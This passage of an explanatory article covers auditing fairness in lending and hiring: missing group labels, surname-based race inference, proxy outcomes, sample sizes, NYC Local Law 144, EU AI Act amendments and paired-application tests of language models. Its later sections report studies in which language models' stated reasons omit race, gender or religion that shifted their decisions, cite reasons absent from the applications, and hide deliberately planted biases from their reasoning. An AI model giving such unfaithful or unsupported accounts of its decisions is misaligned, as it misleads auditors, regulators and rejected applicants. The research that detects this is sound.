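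Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, show how much difference missing labels could make. If x applicants have no label, all of them might belong to the same group. That group's true selection rate must therefore lie between

selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Suppose another 200 people applied in town three without giving their group. Group B's approval rate is 380 of 1,000 among people with labels, but the true rate could be as low as 380 of 1,200 (32%) or as high as 580 of 1,200 (48%). If group A's rate stayed at 56%, the ratio of group B's rate to group A's could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.86. These are extreme cases, since the 200 people are unlikely to all belong to one group. An auditor could narrow the range by checking how many of them the lender approved.

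US lenders often have no group labels. Federal credit rules have long barred them from asking about race or sex for most loans other than mortgages, while mortgage lenders have to collect this information. An auditor of credit card or car loan decisions may therefore have to estimate each applicant's race.

The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for health data and the CFPB later applied to lending. It uses census figures on the racial make-up of people with each surname and on where members of each racial group live. The estimate is

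Pr(group | surname, place) = Pr(group | surname) × Pr(place | group) / total

where the total is the sum of the same product over all groups. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 members of group A and three in 10,000 members of group B. The products are in the proportion 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 3, or 0.6 to 1.2, so the applicant has a two-thirds chance of belonging to group B. The formula assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

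An auditor could assign everyone to their most likely group and compare approval rates. Random mistakes in these assignments would make the gap look smaller. If the method put a random quarter of each group in town three into the wrong group, the approval rates would appear to be 51.5% and 42.5%. The ratio would rise from 0.68 to 0.83, so a lender that fails the four-fifths test would appear to pass it.

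But the mistakes are seldom random, because where people live is related to what they earn. Suppose the method again mislabels 250 people in each group. The lender approves 150 of those from group B, who live in richer areas, and 90 of those from group A, who live in poorer areas. The approval rates would then appear to be 62% for group A and 32% for group B, a gap of 30 points instead of 18.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) studied these errors in mortgage applications, using location as a proxy for race. Assigning each person to one group generally overstated the gap, and the size of the error depended strongly on how sure the researchers had to be before assigning anyone. They also tried counting each person fractionally, so that the applicant above would count as two-thirds of a person in group B and one-third in group A. This tended to understate the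 gap.

Fractional counting understates the disparity when a lender treats people from different groups differently even though they share a surname and live in the same area. These people get the same group probabilities, so the difference in their treatment disappears from the comparison. Inferred labels may be good enough for deciding which lenders to investigate, but a ratio close to a legal threshold needs better data.

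Bommasani and colleagues had no applicant names and did not try to infer race. They expect that their results understate the problem, partly because they had to exclude positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

### European rules on sensitive data

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not among them, so an auditor faces fewer legal obstacles in comparing women and men than in comparing ethnic groups. These restrictions conflict with the aim of detecting discrimination, which may require an organisation to use sensitive data.

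Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally allowed companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The exception is now in a new Article 4a, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows a reference to Article 10(5) replaced by one to Article 4a. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

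*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, sets out the conditions. An organisation may use the data only if doing so is "strictly necessary" and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not serve the purpose. It must limit reuse, keep the data secure and delete it once the bias has been corrected. The new article also extends the exception to developers and users of other AI systems and models.

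The National Law Review reported that data protection authorities had asked in January that such data still be used only when strictly necessary and with robust safeguards. Synthetic records could not replace real ones in an audit of approval rates, because they don't show whom a lender actually approved. An anonymous table of groups and decisions would be enough to calculate the rates, but someone first has to match each person's group to the decision.

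Article 4a allows an organisation to use sensitive data but does not require anyone to provide it. Auditors who want to check again a year later may also have to collect the labels again because of the duty to delete the data.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, including the duty to examine data for possible biases, were due to apply to hiring tools on 2 August 2026, but Galdón-Clavell notes that the date is now 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that some deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2028. Developers are already allowed to use sensitive data to look for bias, but many are not yet required by the Act to look for it.

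### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

Outcome data other than arrest records can also mismeasure what matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents the best-known case. US hospitals used a commercial model to choose patients for a programme that gave extra care to people with complex health needs. The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients' care costs more.

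The researchers studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the same level of illness, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to it. The model therefore rated them as healthier than they were. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if they scored above a threshold. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

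If the hospital had chosen equally sick patients regardless of race, the share of Black patients among those it automatically considered would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The scores were well calibrated against costs, and the bias appeared only when the researchers compared them with the patients' health.

Diagnoses have a similar weakness, since people who see doctors less often may have unrecorded conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results, such as blood sugar in patients with diabetes. By these measures too, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

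An explanation could correctly attribute a patient's low score to low past spending without showing that spending understated the patient's needs.

To measure repayment, a lender has to define default. Suppose it counts anyone who misses three payments within two years as having defaulted. Some of those people will later repay everything with interest. If more people in group B have irregular incomes, such late repayment may be more common in that group, and the lender's records will understate how many people in group B are good borrowers.

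### Outcomes nobody observes

Because the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, its records are consistent with a wide range of true positive rates. In town three, 240 borrowers in group B repaid and the lender rejected 620 applicants from that group. If none of the 620 would have repaid, the group's true positive rate is 100%, and if all of them would have, it is 240 of 860, or 28%. The range for group A is 52% to 100%. Both rates are actually 80%, but the lender could not show that from its records.

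Analysts sometimes predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid by looking at similar people who got loans. If a lender rejects everyone who scores below 50, it has no repayment data below that score, so analysts have to extrapolate. Their predictions may be wrong for the same group that the lender misjudges. Some rejected applicants borrow elsewhere and appear in other lenders' records, but they may be better risks than those who could not get a loan anywhere.

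The lender could instead approve a random sample of people it would normally reject. Suppose it lends to 100 of the 620 in group B and ten repay. That would suggest about 62 repayers among the 620 and a true positive rate of 79%. With a sample this small, the rate could plausibly be from 71% to 91%. The test would be expensive, and 90 people would default on loans they would not otherwise have received.

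When people make the decisions, researchers can sometimes use differences in their leniency to evaluate models. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) does this with the decisions of lenient judges or officials, who approve more cases and so reveal more outcomes. The method works only if lenient and strict decision-makers receive similar cases. It can't be used when a single formula with a fixed cutoff makes every decision, because leniency doesn't vary.

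Employers face the same problem because they never see how rejected candidates would have performed. Barcelona Activa did not systematically record what happened even to the people it shortlisted, so the audit there could compare selection rates but not error rates.

### How many people an audit needs

Suppose the auditor has complete outcomes for 50 people in group B who would repay, and the lender approved 40 of them. The estimated true positive rate is 80%. The margin of error for a rate p estimated from n people is about

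1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For these 50 people, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%.

Comparing two groups takes more people, since both rates are uncertain. Auditors usually plan for 80% "power", which means an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people needed in each group is about

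n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a difference between true positive rates of 80% and 70%, an auditor needs 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01, or about 290, people who would repay from each group. If only 30% of a group would repay, the auditor needs about 970 applicants from it. If that group makes up 5% of all applicants, the lender needs about 19,000 applicants in total.

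| Repayers in each group | Margin of error for a rate of 80% | Gap the audit can detect with 80% power | Applicants needed from a group where 30% would repay | All applicants, if that group is 5% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points | 25 points | 170 | 3,300 |
| 290 | 5 points | 10 points | 970 | 19,000 |
| 1,090 | 2 points | 5 points | 3,600 | 73,000 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The last column is cautious because it assumes no more repayers from the larger group than from the smaller one. With thousands of repayers from the larger group, the estimate of its rate would be nearly exact. About 170 repayers from the smaller group would then be enough to detect a 10-point gap. Getting that many would take about 11,000 applicants in all.

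A small audit that finds no significant gap is therefore weak evidence that the groups have equal rates. In town three, both measured rates are exactly 80%, but with 600 repayers in group A and 300 in group B, the data would still be consistent with a true gap of 5 points in either direction.

The four-fifths rule has the same weakness. Suppose 30 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and the employer selects 58% of one group. The other group's selection rate would have to be about 32% or lower for the difference to be statistically significant. A ratio of 0.7 between the two rates would fall well below the rule's threshold of 0.8, but it could easily be due to chance.

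Ferrara argues that audits should report the smallest gap they could have detected in each group, and uses the term "no-power zone" for cases where a group is too small for an audit to detect unfairness. His method applies an ordinary significance test to large groups and Bayesian estimates to small ones. This prevents auditors from treating a noisy figure as a violation, but no statistical method can make up for people missing from the data.

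### Combined subgroups and repeated tests

A lender can treat women and men equally, and racial groups equally, while treating some combination of sex and race badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named this "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In their example, a model gives a favourable result to every Black man and every white woman, and to nobody else. If the four combinations are equally common, half of each sex and half of each race get the favourable result. The table shows a less extreme version for 2,000 loan applicants.

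| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 of 500 approved (40%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 60% |
| Group B | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 60% |
| Both groups | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An auditor who compared only the totals would find them equal, even though the approval rate for women in group A is half that for men in the same group.

Real gaps of this kind are usually smaller. In Barcelona, women aged 46–55 reached the shortlist at 0.77 times the rate of the comparison group, even though men and women did about equally well overall. In the simulation by Hansen and Loftus, being older raised the chance of an interview for one gender and lowered it for the other. A plot of the average effect of age can hide such opposite trends, so Hansen and Loftus recommend examining age and gender together.

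Combinations of groups are hard to audit because their number grows quickly. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. If 2,000 applicants were spread evenly over them, each would contain 50 people, and at a base rate of 30% only 15 of those would repay. A true positive rate of 80% measured on those 15 people would have a margin of error of 20 percentage points.

Kearns and colleagues weight each subgroup's gap by its share of the population, so a 50-point gap that affects 1% of people counts the same as a 1-point gap that affects half. This keeps auditors from pursuing gaps that are only noise, but an audit can then miss severe mistreatment of a very small group. Kearns and colleagues also prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup among a large collection can be computationally very hard, though they give a practical search method that worked on real datasets.

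Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If an auditor makes 40 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they will produce two false alarms on average even when the lender treats everyone equally, and the chance of at least one is 87%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, but the auditor then needs about 610 repayers per group instead of 290 to detect the difference between 80% and 70%.

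Bommasani and colleagues used a less strict correction, designed to keep false alarms below 5% of the positions flagged. It reduced the share of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%, and on Hispanic applicants from 6.1% to 0.8%. They report both sets of figures because a regulator may investigate a single position, and then the other comparisons may not matter.

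An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing the most important subgroups before looking at the results. Otherwise, anyone who wants a good result could test many versions of the data and publish the most favourable one. Gerchick and colleagues call this "discrimination-hacking".

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of some hiring software. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law took effect in January 2023, and enforcement began that July, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *AEDT FAQ*.

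For a tool that selects candidates, the audit reports the share selected from each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. It then divides each share by the highest share to get an "impact ratio". For a tool that gives scores, the audit instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer does not have to reach 0.8 or any other ratio.

Auditing combinations of sex and race, as the law requires, would expose the kind of gerrymandering that Kearns and colleagues describe. But the law does not cover age or disability, and auditors may leave out the ratios for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often means omitting those for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

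The audits do not have to report error rates, so an employer could report an impact ratio of 1.0 without disclosing that it turned down 10% of good candidates in one group and 30% in the other. The lender in town one would have these figures if it were an employer and repayment were good job performance. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, prefer to call the tests "disparate impact audits" because they measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender.

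The median can also differ from the cutoff an employer uses. In town three, the median score is just below 50, and using it as the cutoff would give a ratio of roughly 0.7. An employer that advanced only candidates scoring 60 or more would have a ratio of 0.08.

Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to November 2024, 116 in total, in 44 reports. Among their findings:

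- 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several had more applicants without this information than with it.
- The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that had published the audit.
- 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In some cases the auditor had generated the scores with a random number function, which would give every group similar results no matter how the tool worked.

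They also calculated how far missing labels could change the published ratios. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the people without labels belonged to each group in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure would be 28%. The second assumption is more realistic, but the published audits do not include the information needed to check it.

Just over half of the audits (53%) reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. Both can be true because each audit contains many ratios and can have a low one even if nearly all the others are high. Galdón-Clavell cites the 96% as a share of audits, which makes the earlier results sound better than they were.

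Compliance is hard to measure because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and outsiders cannot easily check. Wright and colleagues found audit reports for only about 5% of the employers they checked, but the others did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

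In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm summary, reports that city officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible.

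The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Penalties under the law can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but as of 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

The law remains in place, and enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner this year. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division. It advises companies in the city to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

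## Language models: stated reasons and tests with paired applications

Some employers and lenders now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to assess applications. Such a model takes an application as text, outputs a decision and can also generate written reasons for it, but it has no short formula like the lender's.

These stated reasons resemble the explanations of the lender's formula, but they are just more text the model generated. Even if they were accurate, reasons that never mention sex or race would not establish fairness between groups, as the example of the two towns showed. Experiments have found that the reasons can also leave out something that changed the decision.

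### Reasons that omit what changed the decision

Turpin and colleagues (2023) provided the founding evidence on models' stated reasons in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they inserted text into questions to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step reasoning didn't mention the suggestion. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming such a hint. That may be true if the steps it lists did affect the answer, but someone checking for discrimination also needs to know about the influence it left out.

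Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the same problem in hiring. They asked several models whether to interview candidates and changed the names on the résumés to signal race and gender. The models showed little bias when given simple instructions that included a warning against discrimination. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

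Karvonen and Marks then looked for signs of this in the stated reasons by searching for keywords and having another language model, GPT-4o, review the text. They found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason before answering, in a scenario where it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision changed with the name for 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender for any of them.

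Asking for reasons sometimes changed the decisions. When three commercial models answered only yes or no on whether to interview candidates for a job at Meta, their interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason first, but it returned when the instructions also limited interviews to the top 10%.

Names were not necessary for the bias. In anonymized résumés, Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college or a mostly White one, and open models favoured the former. A college also signals prestige and region, so the researchers tried to remove race from the models' internal calculations. They found the direction u in which a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) differ on average between texts with Black and White people. They then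 replaced each activation v with

v − (v · u − b) × u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. This edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, including those from college membership, which suggests that the models were responding to race they had inferred. The evidence comes from open models, while the search of stated reasons covered commercial ones.

### Searching for factors that the reasons omit

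Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to look for race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for biases in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, so that it could also find factors nobody had thought of. Their method has six steps.

1. Sort the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and take three from each.
2. Show these 30 applications to a language model and ask which factors might affect a decision. It does not see any decisions by the model under test.
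3. For each factor, edit every application in two ways, once to add or strengthen the factor and once to remove or reverse it. Another language model rejects factors whose edits would change something else too.
4. Drop any factor that the model under test cites as a reason in more than 30% of its responses to the original applications.
5. Run the edited pairs through the model, starting with 200 pairs and doubling the number at each stage.
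6. Drop any factor that the model cites in more than 30% of the responses where its decision differed within a pair.

What remains is a factor that shifts decisions but rarely appears among the reasons. To test for a shift, the researchers use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs with different decisions. Suppose the model approves only the version with the factor in b pairs and only the version without it in c pairs. If the factor made no difference, b and c would be about equal. The test statistic is

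(b − c)² / (b + c)

and chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues divide that 5% by the number of factors they test. They also demand far stronger evidence to stop early. If the final threshold for a factor is 0.1%, they stop after a quarter of the applications only if chance would produce such a result less than once in about 20 billion tries.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged 2,500 synthetic loan applications, each in two versions that differed in the applicant's religious affiliation. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Arcuschin and colleagues print one pair with identical financial details. The model rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that creditworthiness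 outweighed the same debt.

A 3.7-point shift across 2,500 pairs is about 93 approvals. The significance level Arcuschin and colleagues report implies that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Many flips must therefore have had another cause, such as the model's sensitivity to small changes in wording. Religion clearly affected the approval rate, but no single flip proves that religion decided that case. In some of these cases, a stated reason that didn't mention religion may have been accurate.

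The researchers tested seven models on three tasks. The shifts they found range from 1.5 to 6 points.

| Task | Applications | Factors that raised approval but rarely appeared among the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | Being a woman (5 models), a Black-sounding name or similar signal (5), speaking Spanish (1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | Being a woman (5), minority ethnicity (2), minority religion (1), good English (3), formal writing (2) |
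| University admission | 1,500 | Being a woman (3), minority race or ethnicity (4) |

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. The term would cover a university's preference for applicants from minorities, which the university might defend, as well as a bank's preference for formal writing, which would be harder to defend.

The 30% limit is a choice, but the researchers report that most factors were well above or below it. Deciding whether a response cites a factor also takes judgement. The language model that did this agreed with human readers in 84 of 100 test cases and tended to find citations where they saw none, so the method is more likely to miss an omitted factor than to wrongly count one as omitted.

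The limit can also make a model look fair because it mentions more factors in its responses. Grok 4.1 Fast cited one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, and the method could count that as citing it. The search found no omitted factors for Grok in university admissions, but Arcuschin and colleagues say the underlying biases were still there.

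### When the reasons differ between groups

Models can also treat groups unequally in the reasons they give. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 mortgage applications that US lenders had denied. Each model received every application twice, once with the original neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and once with a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's finances stayed the same. Each model had to approve or deny the loan and choose its reasons from the nine standard codes that US lenders report.

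Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood versions significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of those versions and 34.0% of the others.

The fourth model, Mistral 7B, denied the two versions at nearly the same rate. But when it denied both, it gave more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons, compared with 2.6 for the other version, and chose "other" as a reason in 51% of cases, compared with 8%. A rejected applicant can do little with "other", and US rules require lenders to give specific reasons. An auditor who compared only denial rates would have missed these differences in the reasons.

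Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history in 52.6% of its denials for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of those for matched White neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit history. The racial difference is a problem, but so is the model's use of an unsupported reason in nearly half of all the denials compared.

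These results are a poor guide to what lenders' systems do today. The models are much smaller than leading ones, and most were not trained for the prompt format the researchers used. The prompt also stated the percentage of minority residents, which a lender could leave out. The models had no credit scores or savings data, so they may have given the neighbourhood more weight than they otherwise would.

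### Does asking for reasons make decisions fairer?

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models decide more carefully when they have to justify their decisions. The study used 18 models and résumés without names for 100 jobs in Singapore. The researchers made 4,000 versions of the résumés by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with women or men from four ethnic groups. The models either chose between one of these versions and the original, or scored each résumé out of 100. In half of the runs, they first had to write an explanation of two or three sentences.

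The explanations did not reliably reduce bias. When the models chose between two résumés, the gap in success rates between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged 6.5 points without an explanation and 7.2 with one. In the scoring task, the gap in how often groups achieved the top score for a job rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points. Some models improved and others got worse, but the changes were not statistically significant in either direction. The study therefore gives employers no reason to rely on explanations to reduce bias, but it does not establish that explanations do harm.

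Versions associated with Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, and those associated with Malay and Indian women tended to do worst. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the added details could matter for a job. A robotics club, which they used to signal that an applicant was male, may also suggest technical interest. But when only the languages differed, the Chinese-associated version still won most often in all four models tested.

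### What a paired-application test measures

All of these studies use paired-application tests, which submit cases that are identical except for a signal of group membership. Economists developed the method to study human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes one experiment with more than 83,000 job applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. The method suits language models well because an auditor can submit thousands of pairs at little cost and does not need to know anyone's true group or whether they would repay a loan.

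The test measures the effect of the signal with everything else held equal. It does not measure the gap in approval rates among real applicants. Let a(x, g) be the share of applications with profile x that a lender approves when they carry a signal of group g, and let p(x | g) be the share of group g with that profile, as before. The difference between the approval rates of groups A and B is

Σ [a(x, A) − a(x, B)] × p(x | A) + Σ a(x, B) × [p(x | A) − p(x | B)]

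The first sum is the effect of the signal on applications like those from group A, and a paired test can estimate it. The second sum comes from differences between the two groups' profiles.

The lender's formula would pass any such test because it ignores names, so the two versions of an application would always get the same decision. In town two, the first sum is therefore zero and the second is the whole 40-point gap. The formula would also pass in town one, despite its unequal error rates there.

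For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and had GPT-3.5 score them from 1 to 5. With a cutoff of 5, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants, but with a cutoff of 4 it selected White applicants more often. These estimates were imprecise, and they could not show whether the model preferred one group or the applicants differed in their qualifications.

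The researchers then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, and gave them to eight models. The models generally rated women and minority candidates moderately higher. But when the researchers removed names and pronouns from the original applications, the ratios between groups hardly changed. The rest of the text still predicted race and gender quite accurately.

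Gaebler and colleagues call the paired test "typically a conservative measure of disparate impact". But it can also show a large effect where approval rates are equal. In the earlier example, the lender added eight points to the scores of everyone in group B and approved 80% of each group. If the lender identified group B by name, a paired test on group B's applications would give approval rates of 80% with their own names and 40% with names from group A.

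An auditor may also want to split the second sum, since some differences in profiles are relevant to the job and others are not. *PopResume* (2026) provides a set of résumés for this purpose, built from US population statistics. It separates qualifications that an employer needs from details that mainly act as proxies for a protected attribute.

### Why the audits disagree

Paired tests of language models have produced contradictory results. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, lists eight earlier audits. Two found that models favoured women or minorities, four found the opposite and two had mixed results.

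One explanation is that the models have changed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job applications. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved only the candidate with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

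Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across generations of models and suggest that developers' later rounds of training caused it. A change over time is plausible, but their older generation includes only one model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which is not enough to establish it. Also, Gaebler and colleagues' results complicate the claim, because they found that GPT-3.5 rated minority candidates higher than White ones. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, though, and one asked for a score while the other asked for a yes or no.

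Bias can also depend on what the auditor asks for. Keita and colleagues gave five models matched résumés from women and men and asked for a salary estimate. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Much of this gap came from wording, such as "empathetic" in the female versions and "decisive" in the male ones. When the wording was identical and the model played an ordinary recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models. A woman might therefore be more likely than a man to get an interview from one model but receive a lower salary estimate from another.

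Lukk varied the question while keeping the applications the same. He had 14 models assess requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When they ranked several requests together, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White claimants, while Black claimants did as well as White claimants. Only Asian claimants clearly went from an advantage to a disadvantage, and all of these effects are small.

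Models also behaved differently when the comparison was obvious. When asked to divide $10,000 among requests that differed only in race, nearly all of them gave everyone the same amount. When the requests also told different stories, the average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate bias. This is a reasonable concern, but he averaged the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, so random variation raises the average. Different stories add more variation, which may explain some of the increase.

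Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, asking them to rate applicants, make yes-or-no decisions or rank four applicants at once. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they found no sign of the reversal.

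The order of the list mattered about as much as any group signal. Applicants who came first in a list gained 0.11 places in the ranking, about twice the largest demographic effect on the same measure, although the difference could be due to chance. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and similarly found little or no bias from names, but the order of two résumés significantly affected which one a model chose.

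Vohra and Ravikiran's results still do not rule out a small bias. In hiring, their models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White applicants, about half of Lukk's figure, and the uncertainty range barely excluded zero before the correction. Each domain had only 12 basic profiles, and names were the only signal of race and gender.

### What makes a paired test sound

A test that finds no bias is more convincing if it can detect bias planted on purpose. Arcuschin and colleagues planted 40 biases by secretly instructing a model to favour or penalize applicants with certain characteristics and to keep this out of its reasoning. Their search found 34 of them. Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities to medical triage rankings. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 places as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 places from zero.

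A paired test, like any other audit, needs a stated detection limit. After collecting extra data, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 places for Black applicants in the hiring rankings. That limit is smaller than the 0.067-place penalty Lukk reported for Asian claimants. In lending and triage, their limits were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so a penalty as large as the one Lukk reported could have gone unnoticed.

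To account for random variation, a test also has to compare the spread among groups with the spread among an equal number of repeated runs of the same application. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in an earlier draft, which compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between only two runs. With normally distributed noise, the gap among six is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, even if the model treats every group the same. The draft's ratio of about 2.4, which had been taken for substantial bias, was therefore almost entirely an artefact.

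Paired tests can mislead when the groups' applications don't match. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for a subset of applications, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower. The subset contained different applications for each group, and the gap shrank to 0.01 points when the researchers compared the same applications across groups.

Since results vary with the format, an auditor should test the format the model will use for real decisions, along with several others. The test should include the employer's or lender's own instructions, because Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only after adding such details. If the model compares applicants side by side, each applicant should appear in every position equally often.

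Suppose the lender adopted a language model and wanted to rule out a shift as large as the 3.7 points found for religion. If the decision differed in 14% of pairs, as in the religion test, the lender would need about 800 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size, and about 11,000 for the same chance of detecting a one-point shift. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the instructions.

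## What a single "bias: low" rating leaves undecided

A bank that wants to license the lender's model is unlikely to read every test result and may see only a summary that rates the model "bias: low". Nobody can check that rating until the lender specifies the measure of fairness, the groups it compared, the population, the cutoff, the largest gap that counts as low, and how it allowed for chance.

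In town three, "bias: low" is correct by equalized odds, which the lender satisfies exactly, but wrong by the four-fifths rule, because the ratio of approval rates is 0.68.

Each of the other choices can also reverse the rating.

| What the lender must specify | "Low" is correct | "Low" is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Equalized odds in town three: no gap | Approval rates in town three: ratio of 0.68 |
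| Groups | Women and men in the subgroup example: 60% of each approved | Women and men within group A: 40% and 80% approved |
| Population | Town one: equal approval rates | Town two: ratio of 0.5 with the same formula |
| Cutoff | 50 in town three: 80% of repayers approved in each group | 60 in town three: 72% and 12% of repayers approved |
| Largest gap that counts as low | 20 points: the 18-point approval gap passes | 10 points: the same gap fails |
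| Allowance for chance | Best estimate only: a true positive gap of zero passes a 5-point limit | Whole 95% interval: it reaches 5.5 points and fails |

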